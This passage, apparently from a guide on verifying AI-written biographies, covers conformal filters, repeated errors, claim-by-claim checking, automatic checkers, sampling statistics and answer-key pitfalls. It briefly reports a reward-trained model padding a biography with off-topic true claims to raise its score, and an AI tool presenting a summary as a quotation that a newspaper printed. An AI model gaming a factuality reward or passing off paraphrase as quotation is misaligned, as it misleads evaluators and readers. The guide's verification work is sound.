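The guarantee is also an average over kinds of people. In the comparison by Noh and colleagues, the original filter met its 80 percent target overall, but only 74 percent of the filtered biographies of people with the least-viewed Wikipedia pages were free of errors, compared with 85 percent for people with the most-viewed pages. Setting a separate cutoff for each group fixes most of this gap, provided each group has enough checked profiles. The guarantee doesn't extend to groups left out of the calibration, such as town councillors when the filter was calibrated only on senators.

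Changing the model can also break the guarantee. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, had models write biographies from people's Wikipedia pages, then filtered the results. When the researchers set the cutoff using GPT-4's claims instead of those of the model under test, the share of error-free biographies could fall below the target, especially at high targets. The share also fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones. Calibrating on texts with the same proportion of false claims restored the share but left many more profiles empty. A company that filters its profiles this way would have to check a new set by hand whenever it switched models, and perhaps when it reworded its request.

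### Errors that the model repeats

Every method described so far depends on some sign of uncertainty. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that show none. They asked four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters trivia and science questions, and compared each model's most likely answer with 15 randomly sampled ones. If all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, they called the error self-consistent.

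They then measured how well several methods separated wrong answers from right ones. The score is the chance that a method rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The ranges cover the four models and both sets of questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
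| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Activation probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Activation probe with a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

(The probes were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.)

The result for semantic entropy follows almost from the definition. Wrong answers that never vary have an entropy near zero, while right answers sometimes vary, so the method can rate the wrong ones as safer. The other methods also did worse, which is more informative, and even the activations contained less evidence of these errors.

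A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. The method in the last row of the table gives the first model's answer to a second model and uses a probe on the second model's activations as part of the score. Large models from a different developer worked best as the second model.

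Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer varying errors than the smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If a small model makes 30 varying errors and 10 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 6 and 10, the self-consistent share rises from 25 to 63 percent. Semantic entropy's overall score would then fall from 0.82 to 0.67, although the method hadn't changed, assuming it scores 0.92 on varying errors and 0.52 on self-consistent ones, as it did on trivia for Llama 3.1 8B. No one appears to have measured the share of self-consistent errors in profiles of people, and it can't be inferred from these trivia questions.

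Outdated claims are probably a large part of the errors that the model's uncertainty doesn't reveal. A model whose training text ended before May 2025 learned of no pope after Francis. Ten answers will all name him, so the entropy is zero. The question "Who is the pope?" in a Chain-of-Verification check produces the same name. A probe has little to detect, because the model is recalling a fact it learned well. A false birth year that hundreds of websites have copied from one another causes the same problem, since the model learns it just as it would learn the right one.

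Comparing repeated answers is more likely to reveal an outdated claim if the training text includes the change, because the answers may name both the old and the new office-holder. A date in the question can bring out a newer fact, so comparing answers with and without a date might also expose some outdated claims about people, though this seems to be untested as a way of finding errors. A second model is more likely to help with outdated claims if its training text ends later than the first model's.

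Conformal filters can allow for confident errors, but they may remove most of the true claims as well. This happens when the checked profiles contain outdated offices with scores near the top, because the cutoff then rises above those scores. The guarantee also stops holding as facts change. Suppose that someone calibrates a filter at a model's training cut-off so that 90 percent of profiles are free of errors, every profile includes one current office, and a quarter of such offices change hands each year. Six months later, 12 percent of those claims will be out of date. If the filter keeps them all, and these errors are independent of the others, only 79 percent of the profiles will be free of errors (0.90 × 0.88).

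Web search can find the newer fact, but it can also make wrong answers more consistent. If ChatGPT had answered ten times from the page that put Burke County in the wrong congressional district, all ten answers would probably have repeated the error.

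## How is a profile checked against sources, claim by claim?

A model can repeat a widely copied mistake, or name an office the person no longer holds, without any sign of doubt, so someone has to compare the profile with sources outside the model. Each claim needs its own check because a sentence can be only partly supported. In the 2023 biography test, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

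### The procedure

1. Fix which person the profile is about. Write down a few details that a namesake is unlikely to share, such as a full birth date, a home town and an employer.
2. Split the text into claims. Each one should make sense alone, with the person's name instead of "she" and with any date or place that limits the claim.
3. Give each claim an as-of date. For a claim in the present tense, this is the date of the profile. A past event has its own date, and a birthplace needs none.
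4. Find a source that is independent of the model. Another answer from the same model doesn't count, and neither does a web page that a model wrote. If the profile cites a page, open it.
5. Mark the claim. It is supported if the source states or clearly implies every part of it, contradicted if the source conflicts with any part, outdated if the source shows that it used to be true, and not found if nothing settles it.
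6. Send doubtful cases to a person. These include claims marked "not found", conflicts between sources, possible namesakes, and anything that would do serious harm if it were wrong, such as a conviction.

The definitions in step 5 largely follow the rules that Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) wrote for human markers in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, but add "outdated". Under those rules, evidence about someone else with the same name neither supports nor contradicts a claim.

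If step 4 is skipped, a judge model will still give a verdict, but it may accept many unsupported claims. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge without giving it a source, it accepted 90 percent of the claims in biographies that ChatGPT had written, although human checkers had found support for only 58 percent.

### A worked example

Suppose that in December 2026 a model writes this profile of an invented politician:

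"Karin Holt, born in 1968, is a civil engineer and the mayor of Eastmere. She graduated from Carrow University and spent 12 years in the county roads department before winning the mayor's office in 2018. She rowed at the 1992 Olympics and won the Engineers' Institution gold medal in 2011."

The checker has a file of five made-up sources:

- the official election notice of May 2018, which gives the new mayor's birth date as 14 March 1968
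- the town council's list of mayors, updated in November 2026
- a newspaper interview from June 2018, in which Mayor Holt talks about her education and earlier career
- a database of Olympic results, with birth years
- the Engineers' Institution's website, with its current members and all its medal winners

| Claim | As-of date | Evidence in the file | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt was born in 1968 | None needed | Election notice: 14 March 1968 | Supported |
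| Holt is a civil engineer | December 2026 | Institution's member list: Karin Holt, Eastmere, civil engineer | Supported |
| Holt is mayor of Eastmere | December 2026 | Council list: her term ended in May 2026 | Outdated |
| Holt graduated from Carrow University | By 2018 | Interview | Supported |
| Holt worked for the county roads department for 12 years | By 2018 | Interview | Supported |
| Holt won the mayor's office in 2018 | May 2018 | Election notice | Supported |
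| Holt rowed at the 1992 Olympics | 1992 | Results database: a Karin Holt born in 1971 | Not found |
| Holt won the gold medal in 2011 | 2011 | Institution's list: the 2011 winner is someone else | Contradicted |

Five of the eight claims have support, so factual precision is 63 percent. A program that matched names and ignored dates would also accept the mayoralty, which the interview supports, and the Olympic rowing, raising the figure to 88 percent.

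The rowing claim belongs to a namesake, but the checker can't be certain because the only evidence is a birth year, which might be a typo. A person could settle it by looking for a photograph or asking the rowing club. The medal is a hallucination. The checker can mark it "contradicted" only because the institution lists every winner. If the list began in 2015, the right mark would be "not found".

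The claims about the degree and the 12 years in the roads department depend on what Holt told a newspaper. That is probably enough for a short profile, but a checker who needed more certainty could ask the university and the county.

### Choosing a source

Different sources are reliable for different claims. The table is based on judgement, because there is little measured evidence on how these sources compare for claims about people.

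| Source | Good for | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | The outline of a well-known person's life, with references to follow up | Missing details; few pages on minor figures |
| Wikidata | Dates and lists of office-holders that software can compare | Old entries; shares information, and so errors, with Wikipedia |
| Official registers | Elections, terms of office, company directorships, professional licences | Little about the rest of a life; sometimes only a name to match |
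| The person's own page or CV | Education, current job, list of works | Flattering or out of date; may leave out failures and scandals |

Amatya and colleagues measured how much the choice between Wikipedia and the wider web matters. They had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, write biographies of almost 500 people and checked the claims with VeriScore, a program that compares each claim with ten web search results. When they repeated the check using only the person's Wikipedia article, factual precision fell from 35 to 14 percent. Across all the versions of the model they tested, Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did.

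Web pages can repeat errors, so this doesn't prove that the other three fifths were true. Wikipedia may also have contained some of them, because the program compared each claim with short passages from a 2023 copy of the article and may have missed the right one. Still, the choice of source changed the scores more than any of the five training methods the study compared. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret unless you know which source was used to check the claims.

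A Wikipedia article can also contradict itself. Min and colleagues found that the article on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala listed one award for his directing debut in a table but mentioned several in the text, citing a news article that didn't support the claim. In such cases, the awarding body's list is the better source.

### Four automatic checkers

FActScore automates the procedure with Wikipedia as its only source. A language model splits the profile into claims, a search program fetches the most relevant Wikipedia passages for each, and a judge model labels each claim true or false. Some versions also hide words in the claim and measure how well another model can restore them from Wikipedia. These versions accept a claim only if it passes both tests.

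The checker came within 2 percent of the human scores only when Min and colleagues picked the best version for each set of biographies. The version whose score for ChatGPT's biographies was almost exactly right scored Perplexity AI's 10 points too low. An overall score can also be right when many verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted claims offset wrongly rejected ones, but correcting a profile requires accurate individual verdicts. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a small Llama model did, but its overall scores were often worse because most of its mistakes were wrong acceptances.

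SAFE, a method from 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own, discards claims that are irrelevant to the request, and runs five searches for each remaining claim before deciding whether the results support it.

Zhao and colleagues built BAFE, the checker behind their study of profile length, to fix faults in both FActScore and SAFE. They point out that if a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty said Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, FActScore would reject the claim, because that fact is on the film's Wikipedia page and not on Flaherty's. SAFE can find the fact, but takes almost half an hour per profile if it handles claims one at a time. BAFE checks claims against Wikipedia first, then rewrites only those that fail and runs one Google search for each.

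Three people with full access to the internet marked 786 claims from biographies, and the researchers took the majority's verdict as correct.

| Checker | Agreement with people | Cost per profile | Minutes per profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

At these prices, checking 10,000 profiles would cost about $210 with FActScore, $4,930 with SAFE and $670 with BAFE. Human checkers would cost $40,000 at the 2023 rate of $4 per profile. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FActScore, because it checks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, which is a narrower question than the human checkers answered. BAFE's developers also ran the test, so an independent comparison would be useful.

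Zhao and colleagues suggest two reasons why one search did better than five. Wikipedia pages give more context than the snippets in search results, and SAFE's repeated searches often returned duplicates.

The original FActScore depends on commercial models that OpenAI has since replaced. Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt it as *OpenFActScore*, which anyone can run with open models. They compared four judge models' scores with the human scores from 2023.

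| Judge | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's | Perplexity AI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Gemma | 48.8% | 60.0% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 45.3% | 56.7% | 62.5% |
| Qwen | 42.8% | 49.7% | 52.6% |
| Olmo | 67.1% | 78.4% | 82.4% |

Qwen's score for InstructGPT matched the human score almost exactly, but its score for Perplexity AI was 19 points too low. A judge that does well on one model's profiles may therefore do badly on another's. Olmo was far too lenient as a judge but good at splitting text, so the final version uses Olmo to split profiles into claims and Gemma to judge them.

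Lage and Ostermann then scored ten models and got nearly the same ranking as the original FActScore, with a correlation of 0.99. The scores were lower, with GPT-4 getting 50 percent, compared with 60 or 73 percent from two versions of the original. OpenFActScore can therefore show which of two models writes more accurate profiles, but its percentages are a poor estimate of how many claims are true. Lage and Ostermann report no cost per profile and no agreement rate for individual claims. The models OpenFActScore uses are free to download, but running them takes suitable hardware.

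### Which verdicts to trust

Amatya and colleagues provide the most useful breakdown of a judge's mistakes. Two of them independently marked 300 claims that VeriScore had judged, without seeing its verdicts. VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84 percent of the claims. Where the two agreed, their marks matched 97 percent of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections.

Rejected claims therefore need human review more than accepted ones do. VeriScore accepted 35 percent of the claims in the small Llama model's biographies. If the same rates applied there, about 57 percent of the claims would have had support (0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35). This estimate is rough because a third of the 300 claims came from other kinds of text and the rates exclude claims on which the two markers disagreed.

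With a more accurate writer, an even larger share of the judge's rejections would be false alarms.

### What the scores miss

Splitting a sentence into claims can remove details needed to check them. A claim that Taylor Hackford directed "the film" can't be checked without knowing which film. If the software shortens "Holt was mayor from 2018 to 2026" to "Holt was mayor", it drops the dates, which are the details most likely to be wrong. But if the sentence is kept whole, one wrong year makes the entire claim false.

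Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) propose a compromise in *TriQua*. Their program stores a basic statement, such as "Holt became mayor of Eastmere", and separately attaches details of time, place or cause. If the profile wrongly gives the year as 2017, the office is still marked right and the score is one half. This format suits as-of dates well because each date gets its own mark. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, the scores differed from human scores by about 8 points on average, compared with about 9 for VeriScore. Since the gain in accuracy is small, the main advantage is that a reader can see which detail failed the check.

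Recent models seldom change the meaning of a text when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims by hand. Only one claim misstated the original text, though another 13 didn't make sense on their own. The number of claims is less consistent from one run to the next. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same texts, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the texts, so small differences between two precision scores may mean nothing.

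Padding can raise a profile's factuality score without making the profile more useful. One model in the study was trained with rewards for supported claims. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The answer scored 0.93 out of 1. In another biography, the checker counted "was a community leader" twice because the second copy was worded slightly differently.

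Among the versions of the model that wrote full-length answers, 36 to 46 percent of biographies had at least one claim that was true but off the subject. Leaving out such claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points. But where the two human markers agreed, the relevance filter was correct on 99 percent of the claims it kept and only 55 percent of those it removed. Zhao and colleagues had dropped this step from BAFE because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they studied. Both choices are reasonable, since a small model that knows nothing about a garden designer is more likely to pad its answer than GPT-4o is.

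Omissions don't affect precision. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes how she lost her place in the succession but not how she regained it. Every sentence in it could be correct even though it leaves out the turning point of her life.

SAFE's developers tried to account for this by setting a target number of claims, *K*. If *s* of a profile's claims have support, then

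recall = *s*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A profile with 20 supported claims out of 25 and a target of 40 has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.62. But the target is arbitrary, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing it could shift the score of the same texts by more than 0.1. This kind of recall also counts every claim equally, regardless of importance, so a biography of Mary I could reach the target with a list of her palaces.

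*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead measures recall with more weight on important facts. A reader checking profiles by hand can do something similar with a short list of what any profile of the person should contain: dates of birth and death, main offices or works, and any scandal that dominates the coverage. Writing the list before reading the profile keeps the profile from influencing it.

### Can a model recognise an altered fact?

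Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested whether language models can find errors in finished text. They took passages from Wikipedia and sets of factual questions and had language models change names, numbers or other details in half of them. Some changes were obvious and others subtle. Fourteen models then had to decide whether each passage contained an error, or answer "uncertain", which earned half a point. If a model reported an error, it also had to locate and correct it.

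The table gives results for six of the models on English passages. The fourth column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out the "uncertain" answers.

| Model | Score | "Uncertain" | Right when it gave a verdict | Locating the error (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 17% | 92% | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82% | 1% | 82% | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72% | 9% | 74% | 0.47 |
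| GPT-5.4 | 71% | 16% | 75% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65% | 56% | 84% | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 2% | 55% | 0.24 |

Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the small Llama model was nearly useless. GPT-5 Mini scored low overall, but when it gave a verdict, it was right more often than GPT-5.4. A judge like this may be the better choice if doubtful cases go to a person who has time to check more than half of all cases.

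Most models were much better at detecting that there was an error than at identifying it. A warning that a 30-claim profile contains an error still leaves 30 claims to check, which is another reason to give a judge one claim at a time.

The models did better with entries about things that don't exist. The published figures imply that Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 accepted none of the 500 invented English entries as genuine, although they answered "uncertain" for over 90 percent of them. Profiles of public figures are harder to judge, because the person is real and only a detail is false.

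In the main test the models had no sources and relied on stored knowledge, so the scores don't show how well they would judge a claim if given the right document. Web search results helped five Qwen models detect, locate and correct errors, but the weaker ones could still do worse than the best models did without search, partly because the search results were incomplete or a poor match. The test passages covered many subjects besides people, and their errors were artificial, though models that did well on them also tended to be better at finding errors that models had made naturally.

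*HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025) uses only biographical material. GPT-4 inserted errors into sentences from Wikipedia biographies in English, Arabic and Turkish, and native speakers checked the results. In one altered sentence, Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, resigns after the war had turned "with" Japan instead of "against" it.

Ten models saw each original sentence beside an altered version and only had to name the kind of error: a wrong name or other detail, a wrong relation, or a sentence that was false as a whole. GPT-4o did best, scoring 80 percent in English, 82 percent in Arabic and 75 percent in Turkish. Because the models had the original sentence for comparison, these scores don't measure how well they detect errors. In English, GPT-4o correctly classified 99 percent of the wrong details but only 52 percent of the wholly false sentences, which it tended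 to classify as wrong details.

The sentences could be more useful for testing a checker. Someone could mix a few hundred of them, without the originals, into the claims a judge model assesses, and count how many the model catches.

### Estimating the error rate of many profiles

A company with 50,000 profiles can't check every claim by hand, but it can check a random sample. If the sample contains no errors, the true error rate may still be above zero. With an error rate *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent claims is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the usual 95 percent level of confidence:

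*e* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

If 100 checked claims contain no errors, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 percent. At that rate, a 30-claim profile would contain nearly one error on average, so this result is weak evidence that the profiles are good.

If the sample does contain errors, the number of claims needed to estimate the rate to within a margin *d* is

*n* = 1.96² × *e* × (1 − *e*) / *d*²

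Estimating a rate of about 5 percent with a margin of 2 points takes 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02², or about 456 claims. A margin of 1 point would take four times as many.

Both formulas assume independent claims, but errors cluster within profiles. If a checker takes *m* claims from each profile, the sample has to be larger by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between errors in the same profile. It is 0 if errors are spread at random and 1 if each profile is either entirely right or entirely wrong. The table uses 0.05 as an illustration.

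| Claims checked per profile | Claims needed | Profiles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 456 | 456 |
| 5 | 547 | 110 |
| 30 | 1,117 | 38 |

Checking one claim from each of 456 profiles requires the fewest verdicts, but the checker has to identify 456 people and find sources for all of them. Checking five claims per profile in fewer profiles is probably less work overall.

The right value of ρ depends on the profiles. Zhao and colleagues found a weak correlation between neighbouring claims, but they measured errors against each profile's own average, which leaves out the difference between well-known and little-known people. A collection that includes both will have more clustering than their figure suggests. Sampling the two groups separately helps with this, and also shows whether profiles of little-known people are much less accurate than the overall average.

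To estimate how many profiles contain any error, a checker counts profiles instead of claims, so it no longer matters whether errors cluster within a profile. If about 26 percent of profiles have an error, as the earlier calculation for gpt-5-thinking with browsing suggested, estimating that share to within 5 percentage points would take about 296 fully checked profiles.

### Correcting a cheap judge with human labels

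A judge model can check all 50,000 profiles, but its mistakes bias the result. With *d* again for the share of errors it catches and *f* for the share of true claims it wrongly rejects, the true error rate is

*e* = (measured rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's two error rates from a set of human labels and then making this kind of correction. In the earlier example of a judge that wrongly rejects 1 percent of true claims, the correction turns the measured 1.9 percent back into 1.0 percent. But if the judge wrongly rejects only 0.5 percent of true claims, the corrected rate is 1.6 percent. When errors are rare, the result depends heavily on the rate at which the judge rejects true claims, which is small and hard to measure.

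Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two rates separately. People check a random sample of claims that the judge has also marked, and the average difference between them becomes the correction:

estimated error rate = *J* + (*h* − *j*)

Here *J* is the share of claims the judge marks wrong in the large set, *j* is the share it marks wrong in the hand-checked sample, and *h* is the share people mark wrong in that sample. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that adding claims marked only by the judge makes the estimate more precise without adding bias.

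Suppose a judge marks 4.4 percent of 10,000 claims wrong. People then check another 500 claims from the same collection and find 25 errors, or 5 percent. The judge marks 20 of those 500 wrong, or 4 percent: 16 of the real errors and four true claims. The judge's rate is one percentage point too low in this sample, so adding that point to 4.4 gives an estimated error rate of 5.4 percent.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula for the uncertainty. In this example, the margin of error is about 1.5 points, compared with 1.9 points if the company used only the human labels. People would have to check about 850 claims to reach the same margin without the judge.

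The gain depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. In the example they disagree on 13 claims, because the judge misses nine errors and raises four false alarms. With 25 false alarms instead of four, the margin would grow to 2.3 points, and the company would do better to ignore the judge. This is a problem for accurate profiles, because if 1 percent of claims are wrong and the judge rejects 1 percent of the true ones, there are about as many false alarms as errors. In a refined version, the software multiplies the judge's marks by a weight that it chooses from the labelled sample. The weight can fall to zero if the judge is no help.

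In *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) extended the method to several judges with different prices. They used it to estimate how often Gemini 2.5 Pro's biographies of 524 computer scientists were consistent with facts that earlier researchers had collected about the same people. For example, one biography gave 1945 as the year the mathematician Richard Hamming joined Bell Labs, while the collected fact gave 1946.

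The cheap judge was Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, used alone or in small groups. Each copy assessed the pair and explained its reasoning, then another copy read the explanations and answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". If the answer was "uncertain", the group could discuss the pair for a second round. Larger groups were more accurate but cost more, so the software used the labelled pairs to decide how much to spend on each kind of group.

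With 250 labelled pairs, this method gave more precise estimates at every budget than the labels alone or simpler versions of the method. At large budgets, its 95 percent confidence intervals were slightly too narrow, containing the true value about 94 percent of the time.

The study is good evidence for the statistics but provides little evidence about how accurate Gemini's biographies are. In place of human labels, the researchers used the majority vote of five verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote the biographies. They also started from known facts and looked for them in the biography, rather than checking each claim in the biography. An invented prize would therefore go unnoticed unless it conflicted with one of the collected facts.

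Human labels also contain mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these mistakes carry over into the correction, because the method treats the labels as correct. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, the two markers gave the same verdict on only 78 percent of the claims. When only a few percent of claims are wrong, careless marking can produce more apparent errors than the profiles contain. It is therefore worth having two people mark each claim in the sample independently and recheck the source together when they disagree.

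## When is a profile fit to be used as reference data?

A profile is fit to be used as reference data when a source other than the model supports every claim that someone will rely on, and the record shows which source that is. People seldom check reference data before using it, so one mistake can lead to wrong test scores, wrong statistics or a false news story. Some uses need much less checking than others.

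### Errors in an answer key

Suppose that a company turns model-written profiles into a quiz about public figures and uses the profiles as the answer key. The key is right on 90 percent of the questions, and the model under test is right on 95 percent. If their errors are independent and they never give the same wrong answer, they agree only when both are right:

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

The model therefore scores 85.5 percent, almost ten points less than it deserves. If the model under test also wrote the key and repeats its own errors, it scores 100 percent, although it is right on only 90 percent of the questions. In general,

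measured score = share of questions where both are right + share where both give the same wrong answer

| Model under test | Really right | Score against a key that is 90% right |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 100% | 90% |
| Makes errors unrelated to the key's | 99% | 89.1% |
| Makes errors unrelated to the key's | 95% | 85.5% |
| Wrote the key | 90% | 100% |

The least accurate model gets the highest score. A perfect model can't score more than 90 percent on this test, so any model that scores higher must share some of the answer key's errors. A model that scores 97 percent, for example, must give the same wrong answer as the key on at least 7 percent of the questions.

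Rechecking the questions on which the model disagrees with the key can find only the errors they don't share. In the first example, these are 14.5 percent of the questions, and they include every error in the key. If the model wrote the key, there are no disagreements to recheck. Models from different developers can share errors too, because they learn from many of the same web pages. Someone therefore also has to check a sample of the agreed answers against outside sources.

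An answer key with fewer errors can still be too inaccurate for close comparisons. At the error rate OpenAI measured for gpt-5-thinking without browsing, about 37 of every 1,000 answers in a key it wrote would be wrong. That key would be accurate enough to distinguish a model that answers 60 percent of the questions correctly from one that answers 90 percent correctly, but not to rank two models a point or two apart.

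The same problem affects character sheets, the descriptions that developers give a model so that it can play a particular person. If the sheet for a real politician names the wrong university, the model will probably repeat the error. A judge model that grades answers against the same sheet will mark the wrong university as correct and the right one as a mistake. Such a test measures whether the model follows its sheet, which is enough for an invented character but not for a real person.

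### Profiles in research

How much a researcher has to check depends on what the study measures. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) compares the political leanings of 19 models. The researchers asked each model to "Tell me about" 3,991 politically relevant people, in whichever of six languages it supported. The same model then rated how favourable each description was, without being told that the description was its own.

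To catch descriptions of the wrong person, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each one with the opening of the person's Wikipedia article. They told it to accept any description that "vaguely" matched, even if years or places differed. About 14 percent of the 307,307 responses failed, either because they didn't match or because the model had refused to answer. One model confused Dmitry Pavlov with Ivan Pavlov, the physiologist who worked with dogs. Another gave the footballer Romelu Lukaku an extra surname and said he was born in Kinshasa instead of Antwerp.

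This check suits a study of tone, because a wrong birth year hardly affects how favourable a description is. But ChatGPT's description of Brian Hood, a whistleblower, as a convict would probably pass, because it is still recognisably about him. The study would then treat a factual error as an unfavourable opinion. Buyl and colleagues also published their data, and anyone who reused the descriptions as biographies would be relying on details that the check was designed to ignore.

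Political scientists who need facts about careers often give a language model documents and have it fill in fixed fields. *Elitism in the Aisle* (2026), a study of Chilean legislators since 1834, used a model to extract schools, universities and club memberships from archived official biographies. The researchers matched biographies to 3,174 legislators, about 81 percent of the total. Ngo's *Unveiling Elite Networks Using Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes a similar project on cabinet members, in which people correct the model's output before analysis. *Applications of GPT in Political Science Research*, by Lee, Paci and colleagues, also recommends combining the model with human oversight.

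Zhu, Yang and colleagues tested how well this works in *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026). They first gave models the same Chinese encyclopedia pages that trained research assistants had used to record the careers of 197 officials. The best models found 10 to 16 percentage points more of the career events than the assistants, with little change in precision. The cost was about $0.13 per official, compared with an estimated $6.25 for a human coder.

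In a second experiment, on 398 politicians from the United States and other OECD countries, a model searched the web and compiled a report on each person, with links to saved copies of its sources. Another step turned the report into data fields. This raised recall, the share of known facts that the system found, by 31.4 points compared with using the Wikipedia page alone, but lowered precision by 5.2 points. Zhu and colleagues put precision at 82 to 85 percent, so 15 to 18 of every 100 entries didn't match a verified fact.

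The answer key is the weak point. To build it, Zhu and colleagues pooled the claims from all the systems they compared, and a judge model decided which claims the sources supported. The key omits any fact that no system found, which makes every system's recall look better than it is. The judge may also accept mistakes that models tend to make. Two research assistants audited 500 claims from the Chinese sample, with 94 percent agreement. Errors in the remaining 6 percent could matter for a 5-point difference in precision, but they are unlikely to explain a 31-point gain in recall.

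Even a small error rate can distort a dataset if the researcher is counting something rare. Suppose that 4 percent of legislators belong to a certain club, and a model misses a tenth of the members but wrongly adds 2 percent of the non-members. The dataset would then show a membership of

0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 5.5 percent

This figure is more than a third too high, and over a third of the listed members would not belong to the club. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the errors don't cancel out. If the model makes more mistakes about little-known legislators than about famous ones, those mistakes can also create a false difference between the two groups.

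### A summary printed as a quotation

On 14 April 2026, The New York Times published an article by its Canada bureau chief that quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party. The quotation had him calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats" in a speech in March, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The quotation also appeared in print, on page A7.

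The Times corrected the article on 1 May. In an editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the newspaper said the remark was an "A.I.-generated summary of his views about Canadian politics" that the AI tool had presented as a quotation. It also acknowledged that its reporter should have checked the tool's output. The Times replaced the remark with words from a speech that Poilievre gave in April, and added that he hadn't used the term "turncoats" in that speech. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the Times later reminded its freelancers of its rules on AI.

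A checker who asked only whether this text matched Poilievre's opinions could have approved it. A fair summary of someone's views becomes false when a writer puts it in quotation marks, because quotation marks mean that the person used those words. To check that, the reporter needed a recording or transcript of the speech. A news article that repeats the quotation isn't enough, since its author may have used the same tool. If no recording or transcript is available, it is safer to remove the quotation marks and check the statement like any other.

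### Repairing the text

Once the claims have been checked, the most reliable repair is to set the draft aside and write a new text from the claims that passed. The earlier example of the invented politician Karin Holt had five supported claims, one outdated claim and two that had to go. From the sources in her file, a writer could produce this:

"Karin Holt, born on 14 March 1968, is a civil engineer who was mayor of Eastmere from May 2018 to May 2026. She graduated from Carrow University and worked for the county roads department for 12 years."

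Correcting the draft word by word is riskier than writing a new text from a list of checked claims, especially if the draft mixed up two people with the same name. If a checker replaces the namesake's birthplace but overlooks the namesake's university, the profile still describes two people. The new text leaves out both details because it includes only checked claims.

A model can do the rewriting if it gets the right material. In a third experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a model the same web research both as whole documents totaling about 300,000 tokens and as selected passages totaling about 30,000. Compared with using Wikipedia alone, the passages raised recall by 17.2 points and lowered precision by 0.9, while the whole documents raised recall by only 8.8 points and lowered precision by 2.8. The experiment tested data fields, not prose, but it suggests that the relevant evidence should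 be selected before a model writes from it. The new text needs another check because a model can add details while it rephrases.

Deleting unsupported claims is quicker and needs no new research, but it can change the meaning of what remains. If a checker can't find a source for Brian Hood's role as the whistleblower and deletes only that phrase, the profile may then read "Hood was involved in a bribery scandal". In that case, the checker should delete the whole statement or keep looking for a source.

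Software can also revise a draft claim by claim. RARR, a method that researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced in 2022, has a language model write questions about a text and then searches the web for answers. If a page disagrees with the text, the model edits the text to match the page while changing as little as possible. RARR's developers scored the result on attribution, meaning how well the evidence supports the text, and preservation, meaning how much of the original survives. They combined the two as

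2 × attribution × preservation / (attribution + preservation)

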